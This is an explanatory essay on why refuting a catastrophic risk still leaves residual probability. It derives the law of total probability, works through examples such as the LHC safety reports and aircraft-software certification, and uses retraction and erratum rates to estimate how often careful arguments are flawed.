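# Why refuting a catastrophic risk leaves some probability behind: correcting very small risk estimates for flawed arguments

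## What a safety argument does and does not establish

A global catastrophic risk is a hazard, such as a pandemic or a large asteroid impact, that could kill a billion people or more. Scientists who study these hazards often estimate very small probabilities. Suppose a team studies one of these hazards and reports that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. How likely should a reader of the report think the catastrophe is?

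When a team publishes an argument that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, a reader can respect the team, have no specific complaint about its work, and still assign a probability well above that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call it naive to adopt the team's figure, because its reasoning may contain a mistake that nobody has spotted. Even when the reasoning looks watertight, the chance of a serious hidden mistake may well be much larger than one in a billion. Among a billion arguments that all looked watertight, we would expect a good many to be flawed.

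The team has produced a safety argument, also called a refutation of the risk. This is a chain of theory, modelling and calculation which concludes that a catastrophe is impossible or extremely unlikely. Understanding what such an argument establishes requires a few ideas from probability theory.

### Degrees of belief, conditional probabilities and priors

There are arguably three main concepts of probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). The first is physical chance, such as a radium atom's chance of decaying within 10,000 years, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The second is how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, as when geological data make a Californian earthquake probable. The third is a person's degree of confidence, or credence. Someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in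 it. On a toy rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, that person should be willing to pay up to $80 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim proves true.

The reader's question about the report is about credence, or how confident to be, ideally in line with the evidence. A reader can sensibly be 99% or 99.99% confident that the argument contains no mistake. A purely physical reading of probability is of little use here, because the argument either contains a mistake or does not, and no chance process will decide which. Among engineers, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, also treat probability as credence, for the practical reason that it lets them handle test data and expert judgement in one consistent way.

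A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. A fair die has a 1/6 probability of landing on 1. Given that it lands on an odd number, the probability is 1/3, because 1 is one of the three odd faces. A gambler who priced a bet on 1 at the conditional probability, when he needed the unconditional one, would pay too much.

A prior is a person's credence before seeing some piece of evidence. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Scott Alexander (2010) describes a statistical model that gives the incumbent in an election a better than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. A reader who knows nothing else about the race would have put the chance at 50% before seeing the model. (Alexander admits in a footnote that the figure would be more like 90% for a real incumbent in Congress.) If the model turns out to have a bug, the reader has lost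 the reason for leaving 50% and should move back towards it.

When the evidence is a safety argument, the prior is the probability one would give the catastrophe if nobody had made the argument. Bayesians have long disagreed about how to choose a prior. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that is coherent, meaning roughly that its probabilities follow the axioms of probability. Objective Bayesians also want it to be free of bias, for instance by spreading belief evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Two careful readers of the same report may therefore start with different priors.

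### Sound and flawed arguments

Ord and colleagues call an argument sound if its theory, model and calculations are adequate to support its estimate, and flawed otherwise. Logicians use "sound" more strictly, for a valid argument with true premises, and hardly any applied science would meet that standard. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is not a fully accurate theory of motion, but it is adequate for many purposes, such as predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, though not for calculating the orbitals of an electron.

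Whether a model is adequate also depends on the question, so the same model can support a sound argument about one question and a flawed argument about another. A climate model that gets global temperature and rainfall right may be adequate for some purposes but not for predicting how emissions will affect the well-being of future generations, which depends on changes in local temperature and rainfall.

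A flawed safety argument may still have a true conclusion, just as a pupil can get the right answer from bad working. The flaw removes the support that the argument seemed to give, so the reader has to judge the hazard on whatever other grounds there are.

### The internal estimate and the overall estimate

The one in a billion in the report is the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound. We call this conditional probability the internal estimate. The reader wanted the overall estimate, which is the probability of the catastrophe with possible flaws in the argument taken into account. (Alexander similarly distinguishes between confidence internal and external to an argument.) A short equation connects the two estimates, but using it requires knowing how likely the argument is to be flawed and how likely the catastrophe would be in that case.

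Some safety arguments conclude that the catastrophe is impossible. This is an internal estimate of zero, meaning that the catastrophe cannot happen if everything the argument relies on is correct. The overall estimate can still be above zero, because something the argument relies on may be wrong. Alexander applies the same point to pure mathematics. A proof gives its theorem an internal probability of 100%, so any remaining doubt is about whether someone made a mistake, and mathematicians have overturned many proofs that their colleagues once accepted.

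The axioms of probability assign a probability of 1 to every logical truth. Someone who obeyed them perfectly would already know whether each step of a calculation was correct, and could never be merely 99.9% sure of a long sum. Critics of Bayesian theory object that no human being can meet this requirement, known as logical omniscience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the theory reply in several ways. Some try to remove the idealisation a step at a time, and some treat it as an ideal worth striving for even though nobody attains it. Doubting an argument's arithmetic means relaxing the ideal at least for arithmetic, which seems a small concession, since people make mistakes in arithmetic and know that they do.

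### Why the authors cannot make the correction themselves

Suppose the team adds a last chapter that puts the chance of a mistake in its work at one in a thousand and raises its headline risk estimate to match. The new estimate may well be better than the old one, but it rests on a longer argument that includes the last chapter, which can also be wrong. The team may have underestimated its chance of error or overlooked a way the argument could fail. The new estimate is therefore still conditional on the soundness of the argument that produced it, and a further chapter assessing the last one would have the same problem. Ord and colleagues note that allowing fully for an argument's failure requires an additional argument at a higher level.

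An argument can, however, allow for the failure of one of its parts. Astronomers worried about bugs might have two groups write orbit programs separately. If one program is faulty, the other may still be right, and the astronomers can include in their result an estimate of the probability that both are faulty. The result still depends on the telescope observations that both programs use.

Safety engineers were allowing for flawed arguments before anyone had a theory of how to do it. Bloomfield and colleagues cite British requirements for defence software, from 1997, and for air traffic equipment, from 2001. Both called for a second, different argument, or "leg", because a single argument for a system's safety leaves some doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this as a kind of fault tolerance for arguments, but complain that the reasoning behind it was informal and gave engineers no guidance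 on how much the second leg helped or how confident to be after adding it.

### Parameters, models and mistakes nobody has noticed

The error bars that risk analysts report do not necessarily cover the chance that the argument itself is flawed. Analysts usually divide uncertainty into two sorts, parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty. An astronomer estimating whether an asteroid will strike the Earth has imperfect measurements of its position, velocity and mass. This is parameter uncertainty, and the astronomer can deal with it by repeating the calculation over the plausible range of values. The astronomer must also decide whether the model can ignore the internal structure of the bodies and whether it must include the other planets or the Sun. Uncertainty about these choices is model uncertainty, which the astronomer can address by comparing several models.

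In both exercises the analyst works from a list of values or models. An argument can also be unsound because of something missing from the list, or because of an error that wouldn't belong on it, such as a slip in the calculations or a failure of the background theory from which every candidate model derives. Ord and colleagues therefore find the division into parameters and models too crude for their purpose, because it leaves out mistakes that people make without knowing it.

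Choosing cautious inputs does not solve the problem either. Analysts often take the most pessimistic value of each parameter that the data allow and call the result conservative. But if the equation is wrong, pessimistic inputs do not guarantee a conservative result.

Reliability Ensemble Averaging is a method in climate science that turns the projections of a set of climate models into probabilities. *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, by Parker and Risbey, points out that the method gives a probability of zero to any range of change that none of the models predicts. In effect, it assumes that there will be no surprises. Parker and Risbey trace surprises to two sources. One is a gap in knowledge that the analyst recognises but explores badly, as when a modeller knows that his parameters are uncertain but varies only the starting conditions. The other is a gap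 that nobody has recognised. Either kind of gap can make an argument flawed.

*Don't know, can't know* (2011) has a finer scheme, with five levels of uncertainty. Three are within the model: uncertainty about events, about parameters and about which model to use. The other two, outside the model, are the inadequacies that the modellers acknowledge and those they don't know about. An internal estimate can include the first three. It could in principle include acknowledged inadequacies too, but Parker and Risbey observe that assessors often mention the possibility of surprise and then leave it out of the analysis. Readers who want an overall estimate then have to account for that possibility themselves.

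### Where the idea was set out

The idea that experts can be wrong is ancient. The more specific idea that an event's estimated probability should account for the chance that the expert is wrong appeared in three places within about four years.

Bloomfield and colleagues, at City University London, approached this problem through their work on the safety of computer-based systems. Engineers in that field write a "dependability case", which gives the reasoning and evidence for a claim such as "this component will fail less than once in a thousand demands". Such a claim is subject to two kinds of uncertainty. The first is about the system, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will make the program fail. The second is about the assessment, because its assumptions may be false or its reasoning faulty. Bloomfield and colleagues knew of no earlier formal treatment of this second kind.

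Bloomfield and colleagues show that an assessor's confidence can change the average failure rate he expects. Suppose two assessors agree that a system's most likely failure rate is 0.003 and differ only in how sure they are. For the fairly confident one, the average over all the rates he thinks possible is 0.004. For the much less confident one, it is 0.01, more than three times the most likely value. The effect depends on a lopsided spread of belief, with a long tail towards high failure rates. Bloomfield and colleagues think this is realistic because a failure rate can be far higher than expected but never less than zero. Two of them had earlier taken part in a study of computers in the British nuclear industry, which recommended that safety claims should meet a standard of being "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable". As of 2007, no one had adopted the recommendation.

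Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, circulated their paper in October 2008, during a public dispute over whether the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth. They published it in the *Journal of Risk Research* in March 2010. They do not cite the engineers, and the probabilities they discuss are of a different order of magnitude from the engineers'. If an argument claims a failure rate of one in a thousand, the risk from a possible flaw in the argument is comparable to the risk it estimates, but if it claims one in a billion, a possible flaw can easily account for nearly all the risk.

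Alexander posted his essay on the web forum LessWrong in December 2010, after the collider had come up again in discussions there. He cites neither of the earlier papers and uses no equations. His warning applies to any argument that concludes with an extreme probability, whether it is about an election, a theorem or the end of the world.

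## The formula for the residual risk

X stands for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the safety argument is sound, so ¬A ("not A") means that the argument is flawed. The internal estimate is then P(X | A), which is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) in the team's report, and the overall estimate is P(X).

### Deriving the formula

The argument is either sound or flawed, and cannot be both. So the catastrophe can happen while the argument is sound or while it is flawed, and its probability is the sum of the two:

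P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

To find the probability that two things are both true, multiply the probability of one by the probability of the other given the first. With a fair die, the chance of an odd number is 1/2 and the chance of a 1 given an odd number is 1/3, so the chance of a 1 is 1/6. Doing the same with each part of the sum gives

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

This is the law of total probability, and Ord and colleagues base their argument on it. It follows from the axioms of probability, so readers who accept the axioms can disagree only about which numbers to put in.

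The formula uses three numbers. The team supplies the internal estimate, P(X | A), and the reader has to supply the other two. The flaw probability, P(¬A), is the chance that the argument is flawed, and P(A) is 1 minus that. The risk if flawed, P(X | ¬A), is the chance of the catastrophe given that the argument is flawed. Multiplying the flaw probability by the risk if flawed gives the residual risk, which is the part of the overall estimate that comes from the argument's possible failure.

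The formula is easiest to accept where one can imagine counting cases. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks us to suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in ten million flights, as their certificates require, and that the other 10% turn out much worse, with an accident every hundred flights. A passenger who boards a new model and knows nothing else about it then faces a risk of up to

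90% × 10⁻⁷ + 10% × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

This is one in a thousand, or 10,000 times the certified figure, and nearly all of it comes from the bad models. The percentages are hypothetical, but certified systems sometimes turn out much worse than their assessors thought. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

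With a single safety argument there is no fleet to count, so the reader does the same arithmetic using their credence that the argument is flawed instead of the 10%.

Ord and colleagues illustrate the formula with a square. They divide its width between the case where the argument is sound and the case where it is flawed. The sound part is white with a thin black band for the catastrophe, and it is the only part that the team's report covers. The flawed part is a grey strip, because nobody knows how much of it should be black.

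### The example of a one-in-a-billion report

Suppose the reader finds the argument very solid and puts the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. Suppose he also thinks the catastrophe highly unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and puts that chance at one in a thousand too. These are the numbers that Ord and colleagues use, and they later call their flaw probability "rather optimistic". The formula gives

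P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) = 0.000001000999

The overall estimate is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the team's figure. The residual risk makes up 99.9% of it. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the team's argument had been flawed rather than sound.

Suppose the team does more work and lowers its internal estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻²⁰, a hundred billion times smaller. If the reader's other two numbers stay the same, the overall estimate falls from 1.000999 in a million to 1.000000 in a million, a drop of about 0.1 per cent. Halving the flaw probability would have roughly halved the overall estimate. The extra work might have lowered the flaw probability too, if it included checking the old argument, but it might also have made the argument longer and added new places for a mistake.

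According to Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a central safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson, a law professor interested in how courts should treat such claims, thinks that the chance of error leaves a number like this "virtually meaningless". That goes a little too far. A figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ means that the reader can ignore the risk if the argument is sound and concentrate on how the argument might fail, although it is a mistake to use the figure as the overall estimate.

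### A floor and a ceiling

The product P(X | A) P(A) cannot be negative, so leaving it out of the formula can only make the total smaller:

P(X) ≥ P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

The overall estimate therefore cannot fall below the residual risk, however small the internal estimate is. In the example, the residual risk is one in a million.

The residual risk cannot exceed the flaw probability, because the risk if flawed is at most 1. The overall estimate therefore cannot exceed the flaw probability plus the internal estimate. In the example, this upper limit is just over one in a thousand. Johnson has this limit in mind when he writes that the most one could fear from the collider depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is wrong. He adds that an error in the assessment would not mean the collider was dangerous.

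Engineers reached the ceiling by a different route. In the early 1990s, experts assessing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain could not agree that its protection software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Some of the reasoning at the time seems to have been that, since they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could claim one in 1,000 and treat that weaker figure as certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out when this is legitimate. Let y be the claimed failure probability and x the expert's doubt about the claim. In the worst case, a system for which the claim is false fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

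y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

Swapping x and y leaves this expression unchanged, so doubt in the claim counts exactly as much as the claimed failure rate. To treat one in 1,000 as a safe figure, the expert needs 99.91% confidence in one in 10,000. An expert who is only 99% confident has to accept a figure of at least one in a hundred, however tiny the failure rate he claims. (The doubt here is about the claim, which can be true even when the argument for it is flawed, so it will often be smaller than the flaw probability.)

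Bishop and colleagues found this result too pessimistic to be useful by itself, and the same is true of the ceiling on the probability of a catastrophe. In the example, the ceiling is a thousand times the floor, entirely because it sets the risk if flawed at 1, while the reader put it at one in a thousand.

### When the residual risk dominates

The residual risk is more than half of the overall estimate when

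P(X | ¬A) P(¬A) > P(X | A) P(A)

When the reader trusts the argument, P(A) is close to 1, and the condition is roughly that the internal estimate is smaller than the residual risk. In the example, this holds for internal estimates below about one in a million. If the team had reported one in 10,000, the reader could have used its figure with hardly any correction.

Equivalently, the residual risk is larger than the contribution from a sound argument when the risk if flawed, divided by the internal estimate, exceeds the odds that the argument is sound. In the example, the catastrophe is a million times more likely if the argument is flawed, and the odds of soundness are only 999 to 1, so the residual risk is much larger.

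Ord and colleagues compare how the same small addition affects a large estimate and a small one. The table extends their comparison to five internal estimates, adding 10⁻⁵ (0.001%) to each.

| Internal estimate | With 0.001% added | Ratio of new to old |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.001% | 1.0001 |
| 1% | 1.001% | 1.001 |
| 0.1% | 0.101% | 1.01 |
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 2 |
| 0.0000001% (one in a billion) | 0.0010001% | about 10,000 |

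The table is slightly simplified, because the full formula also multiplies the internal estimate by P(A). This makes no visible difference for the small estimates. For the 10% estimate, with a flaw probability of one in a thousand, the multiplication would subtract 0.01 percentage points, more than the 0.001 that the table adds. The corrected figure would then be just under 10%, a difference that would affect hardly any decision.

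The formula does not include how bad X is, so the same three numbers give a probability of one in a million whether X is a house fire or the end of humanity. Severity does matter in deciding whether the correction is worth making and whether to act on the result.

### Arguments that the catastrophe is impossible

If the team concludes that the catastrophe cannot happen, the internal estimate is zero, the product P(X | A) P(A) vanishes, and the formula becomes

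P(X) = P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

If an argument concludes that a catastrophe is impossible, the overall estimate equals the residual risk exactly. According to Ord and colleagues, safety reports claim impossibility quite often. For the reader in the example, replacing a risk of one in a billion with a claim of impossibility lowers the overall estimate by only a tenth of one per cent.

A theory of how regulators certify aircraft software uses the same special case. Certifiers mostly examine requirements, designs and code, and the current standard lists 71 objectives for the most critical software. By the time of certification, nobody expects this work to uncover more faults, and it does not measure how often the software fails, so it is not obvious why it should support a claim about failure rates. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose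 that the work provides confidence that the software has no serious faults. Because fault-free software never fails, the probability of failure on a given flight is the chance that the software is faulty multiplied by the chance that faulty software fails on that flight.

They then ask how likely the software is to survive n flights without failing. If p is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight, the answer is

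P(fault-free) + P(faulty) × (1 − p)ⁿ

As n grows, (1 − p)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and only P(fault-free) is left. The law of total probability therefore gives a lower bound on the chance of safety here. Someone who is 99% confident that the software is fault-free can be at least 99% confident that it will never fail in the life of the fleet, however many flights that involves.

The same expression shows how a residual risk builds up when people repeat an activity. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the software is faulty, and that faulty software fails once in a million flights. The risk of failure on the first flight is then one in a hundred million. Rushby and colleagues estimate that a successful airliner type may make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights. Faulty software would almost certainly fail at least once over that many flights, so the chance of at least one failure over the life of the fleet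 is about 1%, the same as the chance that the software is faulty.

### How far one argument can lower a probability

Suppose that a flawed argument tells us nothing about the catastrophe. If the argument is flawed, the reader is then back where he would have been without it, and the risk if flawed equals his prior. Putting the prior into the floor gives

P(X) ≥ prior × P(¬A)

So an argument can divide the prior by at most 1/P(¬A). An argument trusted at 90% can lower the prior by a factor of at most 10, one trusted at 99% by a factor of 100, and one trusted at 99.9% by a factor of 1,000. This limit doesn't depend on the internal estimate, which only determines how close the reduction comes to it. An argument that the catastrophe is impossible reaches the limit exactly.

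Alexander gives this limit, without the algebra, in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He was replying to people on LessWrong who, based on a single argument, had put the chance that the collider would destroy the world as low as one in 10²⁵. He thought it would be presumptuous to give that argument more than a 99% chance of being flawless, so it could not lower anyone's probability by more than a factor of a hundred.

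Under this limit, a reader whose prior is one in 10,000 has to be at least 99.999% sure that an argument is sound for that argument alone to bring the estimate down to one in a billion. The required confidence is lower if even a flawed argument counts as some evidence of safety, which is one reason why setting the risk if flawed is a hard problem of its own.

Alexander's example of someone ignoring the limit comes from an online discussion of creationism. A creationist reasoned that a living cell needs 60,000 proteins in about 100 different combinations, and that the chance of the parts coming together at random was one in 10^4,478,296. He concluded that the odds were 10^4,478,296 to one that God had created the cell. For comparison, Alexander imagines someone who has made one statement about a hard question at every instant since the Big Bang, where an instant is the shortest unit of time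 that physicists use, and has never been wrong. That record would justify odds of only about 10⁶¹ to one.

Alexander supposes that the creationist's arithmetic was probably right. But the creationist had calculated the probability of a cell forming by one particular process, in which all the parts assemble at once by chance, and mistook it for the probability of a cell forming without God. Biologists do not think cells arose that way. The calculation needed another term for the possibility that the argument did not apply.

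With that term included, the creationist's odds against a natural origin are much lower. A reader might start at 50% on whether cells could have arisen without a creator, and give the creationist's argument a 99% chance of being sound, which is far too generous. The reader's probability for a natural origin then falls to 0.5%, or odds of 199 to one against. If the reader gives the argument a 10% chance, the probability falls only to 45%.

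### Could the extra uncertainty lower the risk instead?

A natural objection is that a possible flaw makes the risk more uncertain but not larger. The estimate of one in a billion may be too high rather than too low.

Ord and colleagues accept that this objection succeeds for probabilities in general. It fails for extremely small ones. Rearranging the formula shows why:

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(¬A) × [P(X | ¬A) − P(X | A)]

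The left-hand side is the size of the correction. It is positive when the risk if flawed is higher than the internal estimate, and negative when it is lower. In the example, the correction is negative only if the reader thinks the catastrophe is less likely than one in a billion even if the argument for that figure is flawed. He might think so if he had a better argument for safety. Without one, almost any figure he could choose would be higher than one in a billion.

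If the correction lowers the estimate, it does so only slightly. With a flaw probability of one in a thousand, the overall estimate is at least 99.9% of the internal estimate, because it includes the term P(X | A) P(A). It can be as high as one in a thousand, which is a million times the internal estimate.

Uncertainty raises a tiny probability even when it is balanced in orders of magnitude. The objector might reply that errors in small probabilities are usually errors by some factor, and that a factor can be too big as easily as too small. A commenter on Alexander's essay similarly noted that errors are unlimited in both directions on a logarithmic scale. But if the team's 10⁻⁹ is equally likely to be a thousand times too high or a thousand times too low, the true figure is either 10⁻¹² or 10⁻⁶. The reader's probability is the average of the two, which is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times the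 team's figure, because the higher possibility contributes nearly all of the average.

Alexander himself answers that a flaw moves our estimate back towards the prior, as a bug does in his election example. Suppose the forecast of 999,999,999 in a billion came instead from a hallucinating man who says an angel told him. We would stay at 50% rather than adopt his figure on the grounds that it is as likely to be too low as too high.

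Some tiny probabilities need no correction. If Bob has one ticket in a lottery with a billion players, his chance of winning is one in a billion, and Alexander doesn't think he should raise that figure in case he has misunderstood how lotteries work. The lottery may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it rigged for Bob than for anyone else. The risk if flawed (here, Bob's chance of winning if the argument is flawed) therefore equals the internal estimate. The correction is zero because one in a billion was already the prior, before anyone gave an argument.

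In a footnote, Alexander points out a flaw in his own example. The lottery commissioner might decide that everyone is a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways. If that counts as winning, this outcome is probably more likely than one in a billion, and it accounts for most of Bob's chance of winning.

### Near-certain predictions of disaster

The formula also applies to arguments that a disaster is almost certain. The internal estimate is then close to 1, so the risk if the argument is flawed will almost always be lower, and the correction reduces the overall estimate. Ord and colleagues point out that the correction looks one-sided only because they chose to discuss arguments for safety.

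Suppose that someone predicts a catastrophe and leaves only a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping it. Keep the other two numbers from the earlier example, so that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The probability of escape is then

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (0.999 × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻³

This is about a million times the chance the predictor allowed. The correction is a thousand times larger than in the safety example because the world is very probably safe if this argument fails, whereas there was only a small chance of disaster if the safety argument failed.

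Few predictions of doom deserve 99.9% trust. A reader who thinks this one has a 10% chance of being sound, and still puts the risk at one in a thousand if it is flawed, arrives at about a 10% probability of catastrophe. That is far below the predictor's near-certainty, but about a hundred times what the reader would have believed without the argument.

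## How often careful arguments turn out to be flawed

In the one-in-a-billion example, the reader guessed that the argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The overall estimate depends far more on that guess than on anything the team calculated. A reader can improve the guess by looking at the ways an argument can fail and at how often comparable work has failed.

### Theory, model and calculation

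Ord and colleagues split an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. The theory is general background science, such as Newtonian mechanics or, in economics, the hypothesis that markets are efficient. It is too general to apply directly, so the analyst uses it to build a model of a specific case, such as the path of one asteroid. The analyst then calculates what the model implies. One theory can yield many models, and some may be bad.

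Let T mean that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculation is correct. The argument is sound (A) only if all three are true. Applying the multiplication rule twice gives

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C | T, M)

This follows from the axioms alone. Ord and colleagues then assume that a calculation is just as likely to be correct when the model is bad as when it is good, which simplifies the last factor:

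P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

In a made-up example, a reader is 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model given the theory, and 99.7% sure of the calculation. Multiplying these gives about a 98.6% chance that the argument is sound, so the chance of a flaw is about 1.4%. A perfect check of the calculation would only lower that to 1.1%, because most of the doubt is about the model.

The independence assumption seems reasonable but may not hold exactly. Whether a sum is correct doesn't depend on its subject, but a team that rushed its modelling may have rushed its arithmetic too, so finding a bad model should slightly lower a reader's trust in the calculation. If so, P(C | T, M) is slightly higher than P(C), and the simplified formula overstates the flaw probability. The overstatement is small when the chances of failure are small. In the invented example, the flaw probability is between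 1.1% and 1.4% however the calculation's failures are related to the others.

Ord and colleagues stop short of replacing P(M | T) with P(M), and one of their historical cases shows why. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's temperature and its conduction of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its actual age. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to heat from radioactive decay, which Kelvin left out because nobody knew about it, and they count it as a failure of theory. A physicist who left out radioactivity today would have an adequate theory but a bad model. Whether an omission is a failure of theory or of the model therefore depends on what the theory of the day includes, so a reader cannot judge the model without taking some view of the theory.

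The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 yielded 15 megatons, although its designers at Los Alamos had predicted 4 to 8. Their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, that added a great deal of energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Of the historical cases, this one is the closest to a safety argument, because the designers were experts in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high.

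NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error. Lockheed Martin had written control software that used imperial units, but the NASA software it worked with expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues see a particular danger in splitting a calculation between groups, as often happens, sometimes across different countries.

Checking one part of an argument may leave the other parts untested. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects cases of mistaken proofs, quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming's recollection of checking some arithmetic for a colleague and learning that the result was the probability that a test bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. Hamming reported that the arithmetic seemed correct but that he could not vouch for the formulas describing how oxygen and nitrogen behave, since nobody could do experiments at the energies involved.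 The colleague answered that he had wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics. Hamming's check could raise P(C), but not P(T) or P(M | T).

Modelling also leaves the most room for wishful thinking. Ord and colleagues warn of expectation bias, the tendency to reach the answer one wants. Someone who hopes to show that an experiment is safe makes many small choices about what to include in the model, and so does a protester who hopes to show that it is dangerous.

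### How small slips accumulate

Suppose that an argument has n steps, that each has a chance e of containing a mistake, and that mistakes in different steps are independent. All the steps are then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

When n × e is small, this is nearly n × e. Ord and colleagues apply the idea to a paper that formed a key part of the safety report for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States. They count about 30 steps in it. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the formula gives 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%.

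The paper's estimate of the risk was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues say that even a single step with a one-in-10,000 chance of error would overshadow this. But the chance of error must be multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if the step is wrong, so such a step contributes more than two in a billion only if the latter is above one in 50,000.

The table gives the chance of at least one mistake for other lengths and error rates.

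| Number of steps | e = 1 in 100,000 | e = 1 in 10,000 | e = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Mistakes in different steps are not always independent. An author who misunderstands a concept may misuse it on every page, so that the mistakes occur together or not at all. Whatever the dependence, the chance of at least one mistake lies between e and n × e. For the 30-step paper, the range is 0.01% to 0.3%, and assuming independence gives an answer near the top.

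The chance of a mistake in a single calculation, e, is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues could find no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments or in scientific papers generally, so they look at hospitals, where staff do simple sums with lives at stake. Across several studies, the median error rate was about 5% of drug administrations, and between 15% and 40% of those errors were in the dose, so patients got a wrong dose about 1% or 2% of the time. Risk analysts probably calculate more reliably than busy hospital staff and have more time to correct themselves, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are better by many orders of magnitude. They suggest an error rate of one in a thousand per simple calculation. For the 30-step paper they use a more generous one in 10,000. Their suggested rate would put the chance of a mistake in that paper at about 3%.

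The hospital comparison is loose, and I would not lean on it for more than an order of magnitude.

Many errors don't affect the conclusion. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription. In another case, a calculation in pure mathematics ran for 77 hours on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes an estimate that stray radiation and similar causes can be expected to corrupt that memory about 40 times during the run, yet about five repetitions gave identical results. The formula gives the probability of a flaw only if e is the chance of a mistake that affects the conclusion, which is lower than the chance of a mistake of any kind.

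### Retractions and corrections

Another approach is to estimate how many published papers turn out to be wrong, without examining the individual steps. Ord and colleagues use a 2007 study by Cokol, Iossifov and others of papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles from more than 5,000 journals. Journals had retracted about one in 16,000 of the papers (6.3 × 10⁻⁵). Cokol and colleagues suspected that most journals receive too little scrutiny for their errors to be found. Using a statistical model, they estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as those in the top tier.

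Ord and colleagues conclude that the chance of a flaw is probably above one in a thousand. They treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on serious flaws, because a journal retracts a paper only when somebody notices the flaw and it is bad enough. However, some retractions are for misconduct, which they set aside, and they cite a finding that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors. Counting only those would lower the range to roughly 0.0006 to 0.006. The range also depends on the statistical model and is for biomedical papers, and Ord and colleagues say the hard sciences may be less prone to error.

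Retractions miss many mistakes. Retraction Watch's *Retractions aren't enough* (2016) describes retracted papers as a tiny fraction of those that are simply wrong, and gives two examples from its author's experience. One paper claimed to prove a false theorem, and the author learned of the error several years later, when someone mailed a counterexample. In the other, a miscoded key variable made all the empirical results meaningless, which was discovered only when a later collaborator tried to replicate the work. The author, who claims to be a fairly careful researcher, puts this personal rate of corrections at about 0.5%. The rate of mistakes is presumably higher, since both discoveries depended on someone else happening to look.

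Published corrections reveal more errors than retractions do. *Errata in medical publications* (Hauptman, Armbrecht and colleagues, 2014) examined the errata that 20 general medical and cardiovascular journals printed over 18 months. The journals published errata for 4.2 of every 100 articles, and 24.2% of the corrected articles had at least one major error that materially changed how to interpret the data. Together, these figures imply that about one article in a hundred had an acknowledged major error.

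Journals with higher impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, tended to have more errata (the rank correlation was 0.869). This is probably because more people read their articles and find mistakes, not because selective journals publish more careless work. The correlation fits the assumption behind Cokol's model but doesn't prove it, since prestigious journals may be more willing to print corrections.

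*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a language model that searches published papers on artificial intelligence for objective mistakes. Human experts examined 316 possible mistakes it had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or more than four per paper. The true number may be higher, because the model can miss mistakes. But a wrong symbol in a formula counts as a mistake here even if nothing else in the paper depends on it. The figures range from 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to more than four per paper mostly because they differ in how serious a mistake must be to count and how hard anyone looked for it.

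### Errors in published proofs

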